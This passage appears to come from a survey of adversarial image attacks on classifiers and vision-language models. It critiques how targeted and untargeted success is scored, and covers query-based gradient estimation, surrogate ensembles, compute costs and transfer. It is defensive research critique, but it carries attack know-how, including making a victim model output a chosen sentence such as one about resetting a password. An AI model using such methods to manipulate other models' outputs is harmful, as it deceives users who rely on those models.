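Later papers compared their own attacks with AnyAttack, again with a budget of 16/255. The victim model described both the altered picture and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* did this for 1,000 pictures and reported results at several similarity thresholds. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested four closed models, and Nie and colleagues tested ten newer commercial models. Both used a threshold of 0.5.

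| Test | Rule for success | AnyAttack's targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Text highly or partially relevant | GPT-4o mini 38%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 31% |
| *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* | Similarity above 0.3 | GPT-4o 41.9%, Gemini 2.0 31.4%, Claude 3.5 21.1% |
| The same pictures | Similarity above 0.5 | GPT-4o 8.2%, Gemini 2.0 6.1%, Claude 3.5 4.6% |
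| Li and colleagues | Similarity above 0.5 | GPT-4o 0.8%, GPT-5 0.8%, Claude 3.5 0.4%, Gemini 2.0 0.4% (average 0.6%) |
| Nie and colleagues | Similarity above 0.5 | Ten models, 1.2% to 3.9% (average 2.1%) |

Only the threshold changes between the second and third rows, so the change of rule accounts for the fall in success to about a fifth. This is because the judging model is told that a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme, and a score from 0.5 upwards means that they have the same subject. "Partially relevant" is closer to the lower band, and at 0.3 the later results are close to the original 38% and 31%, although the models are not the same. The original figures therefore seem sound as a measure of partial resemblance. A keyword count on 100 pictures supports this, as GPT-4o mentioned at least one of the target's keywords for 44% of them and all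 of the keywords for 4%.

The rule can't explain the remaining drop, from 8.2% on GPT-4o to 0.8%, because the threshold was 0.5 both times. Newer victim models can't explain it either, because the success rate also fell on LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose weights don't change. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AnyAttack succeeded on 37.5% of pictures with LLaVA-1.5 at the same threshold, while Li and colleagues later found 1.2%. The 2025 paper's figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 match the third row to the decimal, so they may come from the same experiment.

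Different images and instructions could account for some of this. Li and colleagues limited descriptions to 20 words, which leaves less room for a stray detail from the target. But Nie and colleagues drew their source and target images from the same two collections as Jia and colleagues, used the same budget and threshold, and measured 3.3% for AnyAttack on LLaVA-1.6, where Jia and colleagues had reported 38.4%. The later test wasn't harsher in general, since M-Attack scored 73.9% in it and 67.1% in the earlier one.

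The remaining possible explanation is that the teams ran AnyAttack differently. The decoder exists in several versions, before and after the second stage and with or without the auxiliary encoders, and Zhang and colleagues found large differences between them. Using a weaker version would explain the low results, but this is a guess. Li and colleagues say they kept every method's original settings, and Nie and colleagues list all three of AnyAttack's surrogates. Until somebody runs the same decoder under both set-ups, the 2.1% on recent commercial models is poor evidence that those models have become harder to attack.

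The noise sometimes changed a model's description of a picture even when it missed its target. Li and colleagues counted an untargeted success when the description of the altered picture had a similarity below 0.5 to that of the source image. Averaged over the four closed models, AnyAttack's untargeted success rate was 18.9%, compared with 0.6% for producing the chosen content. The untargeted rate was 7.6% on GPT-5 and 42.2% on Claude 3.5. Another attack that almost never reached its target had an untargeted rate of 36.1% on Claude 3.5, so that model's descriptions may simply vary more from one version of a picture to the next.

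## How is success counted for each goal?

Changing only the threshold cut AnyAttack's measured success on GPT-4o to about a fifth. With a classifier, a tester compares two labels instead of choosing a threshold, but this comparison treats all wrong labels alike. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 130 for dogs and their close relatives, and an attack that makes a network label a husky as a malamute counts as a full untargeted success.

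In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured how common such mistakes are. They computed adversarial examples on one network, tested them on others, and examined the wrong classes assigned in 289,244 successful cases. Of the examples made from canine pictures, 84.6% were classified as another canine class, compared with the 13% expected if errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes. For cats, which have only 13 classes, the figure was 51.3% instead of about 1%. Over all pictures, 71% of the examples were assigned one of the victim network's top five classes for the unaltered picture, even with a very large perturbation budget of 38/255.

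*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) reports that a classifier's top-ranked labels are generally similar in appearance and meaning, except when two unrelated things happen to share a visual pattern. A stricter test could use ImageNet's class hierarchy and count only errors where the predicted label falls outside the source image's group. For the canine pictures, that would reduce the 53,294 successes to 8,205.

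Researchers can also avoid easy errors by choosing the target themselves. For an image of a husky, a randomly chosen class is another canine only 13% of the time, and the class the network rates least likely is hardly ever a canine. Carlini and Wagner reported results for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest, which shows how much the choice matters. Researchers who choose a target must then check that the network outputs that class, which Kurakin and colleagues did not do when they aimed at the least likely class.

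### Two conditions for free text

For a vision-language model, the tester needs a measure of how well two texts agree. Let $a$ be the model's answer about the altered picture, $r_s$ a reference description of the source image and $r_t$ one of the target image. With a similarity measure $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, the usual rules are:

$$\text{targeted:}\quad s(a, r_t) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{untargeted:}\quad s(a, r_s) < \tau$$

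An answer can resemble both references, so a targeted success need not be an untargeted one here.

In an invented example, the source image shows "a husky lying in the snow" and the target image shows "a fire truck parked outside a station". The model describes the altered picture as "a dog lying in the snow beside a red truck". The truck clearly comes from the target, but the dog is still there. Under Schlarmann and Hein's rule, which requires the exact target sentence, this attack fails.

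### Embedding similarity

The AttackVLM tests measured the similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the model's answer and the target sentence. Suppose this similarity is 0.45 for the model's answer about the unaltered husky image and 0.60 for its answer about the altered one. The attack had some effect, but the score has no natural threshold for success.

Xie, Bie and colleagues (2025) object in *Chain of Attack* that people can't interpret similarity scores. A rise from 40% to 45% may mean that the answer moved towards the target, or only that it moved away from the source.

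Average similarity can also rank attacks differently from a language model judge. Xie and colleagues compared AttackVLM's text and image guidance on ViECap, a captioning model. Text guidance had the higher average similarity, 77.0% to 75.4%, but image guidance scored higher with the judge, 76.6% to 69.3%. One possible reason is that some near-perfect matches can raise the average even if fewer answers match the target at all.

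### Keyword matching

A tester can instead list a few important words for each target image and check whether the answer contains them. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced a version with three levels, which require at least one keyword, more than half, or all. People wrote the keywords, GPT-4o matched them to the answers, and the researchers checked 20% of its output by hand.

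The success rate depends heavily on how many keywords must match. On GPT-4o, that paper's M-Attack matched at least one keyword for 82% of 100 pictures, more than half for 54%, and all for 13%. Jia and colleagues later reported 92%, 76% and 27% for a stronger attack.

In the invented case, the keywords might be "fire truck", "parked" and "station". The matching instructions accept words of similar meaning, so "truck" could count as "fire truck". The answer would then pass the loosest level and fail the other two. It might fail all three in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), where GPT-4o picks nouns from the target's caption and only those nouns or their listed synonyms count. A "keyword matching rate" can therefore measure different things in different papers.

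Some keyword matches are also coincidences, because common words such as "man" or "street" appear in descriptions of many unrelated pictures. AttackVLM almost never worked on GPT-4o by the judge's rule, but it still matched at least one keyword for 7% to 9% of pictures.

### A language model as judge

Most recent papers use a language model to rate the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1. This handles paraphrases well, because the model can give a high score to "some men playing volleyball on a beach" and "a few guys playing beach volleyball", which share few words but describe the same scene. However, the model's usual instructions are to ignore fine details, so its score is a poor test of an attack meant to change one detail, such as the colour of a coat.

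The threshold is also arbitrary. These are M-Attack's results for 1,000 pictures on GPT-4o, with only the threshold changing:

| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 86.8% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 23.4% | 5.6% |

The judge evidently gives some scores more often than others. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 removes a quarter of the pictures, but raising it further to 0.5 removes no more. It may therefore matter whether a score exactly at the threshold counts.

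The threshold can even change which of two attacks looks better. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack succeeded more often than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1% versus 19.4%) but less often at 0.5 (4.6% versus 5.5%). Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so these results don't establish which attack is better on that model.

A judge might score the invented answer 0.4 for similarity to the fire truck and 0.7 for similarity to the husky. The targeted attack then succeeds at a threshold of 0.3 and fails at 0.5. The untargeted attack fails at both, because the model still describes a dog in the snow.

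Some researchers still use keywords alongside judges to count successes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Chain of Attack's single scale

Xie and colleagues proposed one judgement to cover both goals. The judge sees the source text, the target text and the model's answer, reasons step by step, and gives one of three scores:

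- 0 if the answer is similar to the source text
- 0.5 if it is unrelated to both texts, so the attack has fooled the model without producing the target
- 1 if it is roughly similar to the target text and the main objects agree

In one published example, the source is a rooster in a field, the target is a horse-drawn trolley full of people, and the model describes a small bus on a street. The judge gives 0.5 because a bus is close to a trolley but not close enough. In the printed instructions, the rule for a score of 1 mistakenly compares the answer with "the actual generated text", which is the answer itself. The published examples suggest that the judge still applied the rule as intended.

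Comparing the answer with both texts at once is a real improvement, but the way Xie and colleagues average the scores is misleading. Their targeted success rate is the mean score, so every answer that is merely wrong adds half a point. They also report the share of answers that scored at least 0.5. If $F$ is the share of full successes and $H$ the share of answers that only fooled the model, the two published numbers are:

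$$\text{Target} = F + \tfrac{1}{2}H \qquad \text{Fool} = F + H \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad F = 2\,\text{Target} - \text{Fool}$$

The last column below applies this to the results for their own attack at 8/255. The GPT-4o figures come from the supplement to *Chain of Attack*.

| Victim | Target, as published | Fool, as published | Full successes, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
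| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 22.5% | 0.3% |

Half points make up nearly all of the published success rate on LLaVA and GPT-4o, where the attack almost never produced the chosen content, but they hardly affect the rate on UniDiffuser. Li and colleagues later tested Chain of Attack on other pictures with a threshold of 0.5 and found targeted success of 0.1% on both LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, which is much closer to the calculated column than to the published one.

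The scale also has no score for an answer that mixes source and target. The invented answer is similar to the source text, so the judge should give it 0, and that score does not reflect the red truck.

| Rule | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target sentence | Failure | (Not defined) |
| Embedding similarity | Up from 0.45 to 0.60, no verdict | (Not measured) |
| At least one keyword | Success | (Not defined) |
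| More than half the keywords | Failure | (Not defined) |
| Judge, threshold 0.3 | Success | Failure |
| Judge, threshold 0.5 | Failure | Failure |
| Chain of Attack's scale | Failure | Failure |

### Whose description is the reference?

The reference descriptions can come from the victim model, which describes the unaltered source and target images, or from people. Li and colleagues used both kinds to test their attack, MPCAttack, on four closed models. They used each model's own descriptions for ImageNet pictures, which have no captions, and the captions supplied with the collection for Flickr30K. Both tests used a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 16/255. The table gives averages over the four models and includes Chain of Attack as an example of an attack that hardly works on them.

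| Attack and goal | ImageNet, model's own descriptions | Flickr30K, human captions |
|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack, targeted | 63.4% | 19.1% |
| MPCAttack, untargeted | 90.6% | 54.9% |
| Chain of Attack, targeted | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Chain of Attack, untargeted | 13.5% | 25.3% |

Li and colleagues suggest that MPCAttack's rates fell because each Flickr30K picture has five captions written from different perspectives, and a model's description may not cover everything in them. This could explain part of the fall in targeted success, since a model's description of the altered picture has to match what a person chose to mention about the target, whereas on ImageNet it only has to match how the same model describes the target.

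But the change of reference can't explain the untargeted results. If human captions agree less well with anything the model writes, more answers should fall below the threshold for similarity to the source, and untargeted success should rise. Chain of Attack's rate did nearly double, although the attack probably changed few of the answers, but MPCAttack's rate fell by 36 points. The Flickr30K pictures themselves must therefore have been harder to attack, or at least harder to move away from their original descriptions. We won't know how much of the drop from 63.4% to 19.1% comes from the reference until someone scores the same altered pictures against both kinds of reference.

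### Changed answers and chosen content

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao measured the two goals separately on the same answers. They used seven target sentences, seven pictures, fifteen questions and four open models, with different sets of surrogates. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer about the unaltered picture and one about the altered picture. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

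To detect any change, a program compared the characters of the answers about the unaltered and altered pictures and counted a similarity below 0.85 as a change. To detect the chosen content, a judge model checked the answer about the altered picture for anything related to the target sentence that the other answer didn't contain. It classified each match as the sentence itself, a close variant (such as "account number" for "card number") or a fragment of the same theme.

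| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, by character comparison | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Any trace of the chosen content | 50 | 0.756% |
| The sentence or a close variant | 19 | 0.287% |
| The sentence verbatim or nearly so | 2 | 0.030% |

This attack succeeds in two thirds of cases if any changed answer counts, but almost never if the answer must contain the target sentence. The character comparison is a very loose test of change, however. The invented answer counts as changed because its similarity to "a husky lying in the snow" is only 0.60, although both describe the same scene. When the judge also rated how far the meaning had shifted, it found a substantial change in 46.6% of pairs, still about 60 times the share with any trace of the target.

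The average of 66.4% also combines very different results across models. Three models changed their answers in 98.6% to 100% of pairs, while the fourth, BLIP-2, never did. According to the paper's appendix, BLIP-2 repeated the question for both the unaltered and the altered picture. The paper calls it immune, but its unchanged answers can't show whether the attack affected it, because it didn't describe either picture. Without BLIP-2, about 99.5% of answers changed and 1.1% contained a trace of the target.

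The low figures for chosen content are weak evidence about targeted attacks in general. Liu and Lao first computed an image that made the surrogates produce the sentence, then passed that image through AnyAttack's decoder to get noise for ordinary photographs. The decoder carries image features, not sentences, so much of the wording was probably lost. Schlarmann and Hein computed their perturbations directly on the victim model and got one exact sentence in every output at a quarter of this budget.

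Liu and Lao report no test with random noise of the same strength, so some of the changed answers, and perhaps a few of the 50 traces, might have appeared without any attack. They describe checking the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against a "human" labeller, but the labels came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models agreed well on the chosen content, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show that either would agree with people. In the sample, DeepSeek missed two of three close variants and two of six theme fragments that Claude had marked, so the true number of traces may be somewhat higher than 50.

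### What a success rate needs beside it

A success rate means little unless the report also states the goal, the reference, the threshold, the clean baseline and the perturbation budget. The clean baseline is the success rate under the same rule on unaltered pictures. The budget matters as much as the threshold. With the same success rule, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 26% at a budget of 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 95% at 16/255.

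Papers most often leave out the clean baseline. Li and colleagues give the other four items for MPCAttack but don't score unaltered pictures. The baseline hardly matters for a targeted attack, since a model shown a husky will rarely describe a fire truck, but it can matter a great deal for an untargeted one. On Claude 3.5 with human captions, MPCAttack's untargeted success was 65.2%, but Chain of Attack, which almost never reaches its target, scored 51.4%. If Claude's descriptions of unaltered pictures also fail to match the captions about half the time, the attack didn't cause most of MPCAttack's apparent success there.

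## How much more does a chosen error cost?

A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region where the picture starts, so it can cross whichever boundary is nearest. A targeted attack has to end in the region for a chosen label, which may be much further away or lie behind another region.

A linear classifier shows the difference in numbers. It gets each label's score by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, and each label has its own weights. When an attack changes a pixel, the gap between two scores changes by the size of that change times the difference between the two weights. The attack closes the gap fastest by moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction helps. To bring label $j$ level with the correct label $y$, it needs a budget of:

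$$\epsilon_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\sum_i |w_{y,i} - w_{j,i}|}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of label $j$ and $w_{j,i}$ is its weight for pixel $i$. Suppose a picture of a husky scores 3.0 for "husky", 2.6 for "malamute" and 0.0 for "cat", and the absolute weight differences between any two labels sum to 20. The score for "malamute" matches the score for "husky" at a budget of 0.4/20 = 0.02, or about 5/255. Making "cat" the top label takes a budget of at least 3.0/20 = 0.15, or about 38/255.

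The figure for "malamute" is all an untargeted attack needs, since the slightest further change produces an error. The figure for "cat" is only a lower bound, because "cat" has to beat "malamute" as well as "husky", and the same pixels affect both contests. Suppose the pixels fall into three groups, and raising a whole group by 1 has these effects:

| Pixels | "Cat" gains on "husky" | "Cat" gains on "malamute" |
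|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 5 |
| Group B | 5 | 10 |
| Group C | 5 | −5 |

Raising every pixel by 0.15 gains "cat" 3.0 on "husky", which brings them level. But "cat" gains only 1.5 on "malamute" and remains 1.1 behind it, so the classifier predicts "malamute", and the targeted attack fails even though it causes an error. To beat both labels, the attack has to raise groups A and B by 0.187 and group C by only 0.04, which requires a budget of about 48/255.

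The boundaries of a real network are curved, so this calculation holds only close to the picture. The label with the second-highest score also does not always have the nearest boundary. If the weight differences between "husky" and "cat" added up to more than 150, "cat" would reach the same score as "husky" before "malamute" did.

### Distances measured on classifiers

Carlini and Wagner measured such distances in 2016 on three undefended networks. Using the networks' weights, they searched for the smallest change that would produce the target class, and they always found one. The table gives the average change for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target. The easiest target amounts to an untargeted attack.

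| Pictures and measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, largest change to a pixel | 33/255 | 41/255 | 59/255 |
| Small colour photographs, largest change to a pixel | 2.3/255 | 3.3/255 | 4.8/255 |
| ImageNet, largest change to a pixel | 1/255 | 1.5/255 | 2.6/255 |
| ImageNet, straight-line length of the change | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

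On ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel was about two and a half times as big for the hardest target as for the easiest. This probably understates the difference, because a pixel in a digital picture can't change by less than one level, and the easiest target needed only one. The straight-line length of the change was seven times as great for the hardest target, and the number of pixels changed was more than a hundred times as great. The ImageNet tests also covered only 100 randomly chosen target classes, so the nearest boundary may have been closer than the table suggests.

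These networks are old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest. But they show that an attacker with the weights could use a change nobody would see to reach even the hardest class tried.

### Both goals on vision-language models

Tests on vision-language models usually fix the budget and compare success rates instead. Zini and colleagues, at the French company Thales, did this for targeted and untargeted attacks on four open models. They paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with another, chosen at random, as the target image. The untargeted attack used only the source image. Both attacks ran for 50 steps on the image encoder.

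Each model then described the altered photograph in one sentence. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether that sentence was close in meaning to the description of the target, or different from that of the source. These are the average success rates over four runs:

| Model | Goal | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Untargeted | 93.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
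| | Targeted | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | Untargeted | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | Targeted | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | Untargeted | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| | Targeted | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Untargeted | 93.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| | Targeted | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

At the smallest budget, about 13/255, the untargeted attack succeeded at least 93.0% of the time on every model, while the targeted attack succeeded between 2.0% and 41.2% of the time.

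The judge may have widened this gap. If it tends to classify sentences as different, it raises the untargeted rate and lowers the targeted one. Zini and colleagues don't report how often it detects a difference when only random noise is added to a picture. This omission matters most at a budget of 0.20, where each pixel value can move by 51 levels and noise alone might change many descriptions.

### Random pairs and 50 steps

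Zini and colleagues point out that random pairs make the targeted attack hard, since it may have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp in a bedroom. An attacker who can choose the source picture could start from one that already resembles the target, but random pairs are a fair test for an attacker who has to alter a particular picture. An attack can also succeed with an unrelated target, as Schlarmann and Hein's sentence about resetting a password showed.

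The optimiser is a more likely reason for the low rates. A budget of 0.20 allows every change that a budget of 0.05 allows, so the best possible attack can't get worse with the larger budget. If the budget were the obstacle, we would expect quadrupling it to help a good deal, but the targeted rate rose by less than five points on Granite-Vision, by about three on FastVLM, and not at all on Phi-3.5.

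One possible cause is the size of the steps. Zini and colleagues say they used a method that follows the gradient's sign, but the procedure in their paper multiplies the step size by the gradient itself. If their code does the same, the image barely changes wherever the gradient is small.

Fifty steps may also be too few. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack kept improving for thousands of steps, and Malik and colleagues allowed theirs up to 10,000. Both teams also computed gradients through the whole model and aimed for a specific sentence as output, so their attacks differ from the Thales test in more than the number of steps.

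*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack on BLIP-2 changed the model's answer and how often it produced the chosen one. The attack is meant to protect people's privacy by altering photographs so that the model answers "Unknown" to private questions, such as a person's age, but still answers other questions correctly. After 1,650 steps with a budget of 16/255, the answer changed for 93.1% of the private questions and became "Unknown" for 93.0%. The targeted rate levelled off only after about 600 steps. The attack used only a fifth of the private questions to compute the alterations, so its effect carried over to the rest.

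The two rates seem to come from the same altered photographs, scored under two rules for success. If so, nearly every answer that changed became the chosen one. However, "Unknown" is an easy target because it is a single word and would be a reasonable answer to many of these questions anyway.

Better guidance can also narrow the gap between untargeted and targeted success. On LLaVA, Wang and colleagues found that text guidance at the final layer stopped the model from describing the source in 67.7% of cases and produced the target in 27.6%. When they added five target images and intermediate layers, the rates rose to 99.6% and 96.4%.

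The Thales figures therefore measure how far 50 steps of one attack got, and a stronger targeted attack would probably do much better on the same models. The Phi-3.5 result is especially weak evidence of robustness, although Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust to targeted attacks. Its descriptions changed as easily as Qwen2.5-VL's. Zini and colleagues also had to adapt the attack to each model's encoder, and their version for Phi-3.5 may have suited it poorly.

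### Estimating a gradient from answers

With black-box access, an attacker can still estimate a gradient by asking the victim about many slightly different pictures. Zhao and colleagues added such a stage to AttackVLM. They started from a picture already altered with image guidance and asked the victim to describe it with various random patterns added. Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between the victim's answer about picture $x$ and the target sentence, according to a CLIP text encoder. With $N$ random patterns $r_n$ and a small scale $\sigma$, the estimate is:

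$$\nabla s(x) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[s(x+\sigma r_n)-s(x)\big]\,r_n$$

Suppose the target is "a coconut" and the current answer has a similarity of 0.40 to it. Adding one pattern changes the victim's answer to include a brown ball and raises the similarity to 0.46, so the pattern gets a weight of +0.06 in the sum. Another pattern lowers the similarity to 0.38 and gets a weight of −0.02. If a pattern leaves the answer unchanged, its weight is zero and the attacker has wasted a query. This is a particular problem when the output is text, because a small change to a picture often doesn't alter a single word.

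Zhao and colleagues used 100 queries for each of 8 steps, or 800 per picture. Each picture has 150,528 pixel values, so even if the similarity changed smoothly, a direction estimated from 100 random patterns would have a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{100/150{,}528} = 0.026$ to the true gradient. A step in that direction would gain roughly 3% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

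The queries still raised the average similarity between answer and target, by 0.04 to 0.14 on five of the six victims and from 0.476 to 0.791 on Img2Prompt, where image guidance alone had done almost nothing. A rise was expected because the queries directly maximise this kind of similarity, but it appeared with all five text encoders that Zhao and colleagues used for scoring. When they split a fixed budget between the two stages on UniDiffuser, a combination worked better than either stage alone.

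### What the target adds to the number of queries

Zhao and colleagues used queries only for targeted attacks, so the difference between the goals has to come from classifiers. *Square Attack* (2019) describes an attack that doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It changes a random square of the picture, asks the classifier for its scores, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The paper compares it with earlier attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, using a budget of 0.05 for both goals and a random class as the target. These are the average numbers of queries for a successful attack:

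| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 197 | 4,584 | 23 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 8,814 | 19 |
| DFO-CMA | 630 | 6,662 | 11 |
| Parsimonious | 722 | 7,184 | 10 |
| Bandits | 957 | 25,341 | 26 |

Targeted attacks thus took 10 to 26 times as many queries on average as untargeted ones. The difference can be larger for a typical picture, because a few difficult pictures raise the untargeted average. Square Attack's median was 24 queries untargeted and 2,859 targeted. On another classifier, VGG-16, the untargeted median was one query, so the attack's initial striped pattern was enough to fool it on at least half of the pictures.

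The untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries and the targeted ones up to 100,000. This difference can't explain the ratios, because the untargeted attacks in the table failed on at most 3.4% of pictures.

The targeted version of Square Attack also needed a different loss. With the margin loss, the target's strongest rival may keep changing when there are as many labels as in ImageNet, just as "malamute" would take over from "husky" in the linear example. *Square Attack* suggests that successive changes to the picture then tend to cancel each other out, so it uses cross-entropy instead.

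*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an attack on classifiers that return only a label, without scores. It starts from a picture the classifier labels differently from the source image and moves it closer to the source. For an untargeted attack, the starting picture is the source image mixed with enough noise to cause an error. For a targeted one, it is a real photograph of the target class. The attack finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance to the source, then adds small random changes there. The returned labels show which side of the boundary each change falls on, and the attack uses them to estimate a direction for its next step.

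The resulting distance shrinks as the number of queries grows. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel, in brightness levels out of 255. Pixel values were continuous in the experiment, so the change can be smaller than one level.

| Pictures | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Untargeted | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
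| | Targeted | 34 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Untargeted | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| | Targeted | 62 | 32 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Untargeted | 15 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| | Targeted | 84 | 56 | 23 |

On ImageNet, the targeted attack still needed a larger change after 20,000 queries than the untargeted attack did after 1,000. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the untargeted attack found an error closer to the source image than on CIFAR-10, which has 10, while the targeted attack ended further away. Both collections have images of the same size, so the number of classes probably explains much of the difference.

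Part of the gap may come from the search. The targeted attack starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* warns that a bad starting point can leave the attack stuck far from the source.

Attacks of this kind have since become more efficient, but Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still call the number of queries a "major obstacle" when the classifier returns only a label. Their method, described in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods.

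Knowledge from other networks can replace most of the queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that an attack using such knowledge reached its target on the ImageNet classifier DenseNet-169 in 93.7% of cases, with about two queries on average. On DeiT-Base, a classifier with a different architecture, it reached its target in 64% of cases with about 60 queries. The attacks in the older tests therefore needed tens of thousands of queries because they started with no knowledge of the victim.

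### Computing time

With white-box access, a step of a targeted attack takes about as long as a step of an untargeted one, because each runs the network forwards and backwards once. A targeted attack therefore takes more computing time only if it needs more steps. Choosing text or image guidance hardly affects the time either. Zhao and colleagues timed 100 steps of each on five surrogate models, and the times never differed by more than about 2%.

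The number of surrogates and the amount of work in each step matter much more. The 2026 attacks in this table use several surrogates, and most also process several cropped views of the picture at every step. Nie and colleagues timed these attacks, including M-Attack-V2 (a successor to M-Attack) and Jia and colleagues' FOA-Attack.

| Attack | Guidance | Time per picture | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
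| AttackVLM, 1 surrogate | Text | 0.5 to 0.9 seconds | A100 |
| AttackVLM, 1 surrogate | Target image | 0.5 to 0.9 seconds | A100 |
| Zini and colleagues, encoder of Qwen2.5-VL | Target image, or source image alone | about 100 seconds | H100 |
| MPCAttack, 6 surrogates | Target image and text | about 79 seconds | RTX 4090 |
| O-Attack, 3 surrogates | Target image and text | about 86 to 245 seconds | RTX 4090 |
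| M-Attack-V2, 4 surrogates | Target image | about 283 seconds | RTX 4090 |
| FOA-Attack, 3 surrogates | Target image | about 284 seconds | RTX 4090 |
| AnyAttack | Target image | One pass through the decoder, after training | A100 |

The rows can't be ranked because the hardware and the results differ. The A100 and H100 are data-centre processors, while the RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card. AttackVLM is fast, but its pictures had almost no effect on LLaVA in 2023. A slower attack isn't always more successful. In Nie and colleagues' test on six commercial models, FOA-Attack averaged 46.2% success, while MPCAttack averaged 69.7% in little more than a quarter of the time.

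Within a single attack method, extra time does raise the success rate. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of views in O-Attack from 3 to 10, the time per picture rose from 86 to 245 seconds and average success rose from 71.7% to 81.4%.

Attacking through a full model also takes more memory. Zini and colleagues needed 44% to 47% of an 80 GB card, compared with 13% to 16% when they used the encoder alone.

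AnyAttack does nearly all of its computation during training. Zhang and colleagues ran the first stage for 520,000 steps on three A100s, processing 936 million images in all, which means they went through their collection more than twice. After training, each new target takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder.

Whether training saves processor time overall depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. Zhang and colleagues don't give the training time, but suppose it was ten days, or about 2.6 million processor-seconds. Ignoring differences in hardware, an attacker would have to alter over four million pictures for training to use less processor time than AttackVLM, which takes 0.6 seconds per picture. Compared with an attack that takes 245 seconds per picture, training would save time after about 10,600 pictures.

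## Do chosen errors carry over to models the attacker cannot see?

An attacker who can't access the victim model's weights and doesn't want to send it thousands of queries has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether attacks transfer when the attacker wants a specific wrong label, as well as when any wrong label will do.

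They used five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they picked a target label far in meaning from the true one. They altered the photographs using either a single network or four at once, then tested them on a network they hadn't used. The table gives the results for each victim network, with ranges covering the four possible single surrogates.

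| Victim | Any error, one surrogate | Chosen label, one surrogate | Any error, four surrogates | Chosen label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 1–4% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 1–2% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 0–3% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 1–2% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 1% | 95% | 11% |

With one surrogate, most untargeted examples transferred. The targeted attack always succeeded on the surrogate itself, but the chosen label almost never transferred. The root mean square of the changes was about 23 brightness levels, more than any attack with a budget of 16/255 could produce. Even larger changes didn't help the chosen label transfer.

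### Shared boundaries, different neighbours

To find out why, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions in the space of all pictures, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction. They recorded the label each network gave at every point on this plane.

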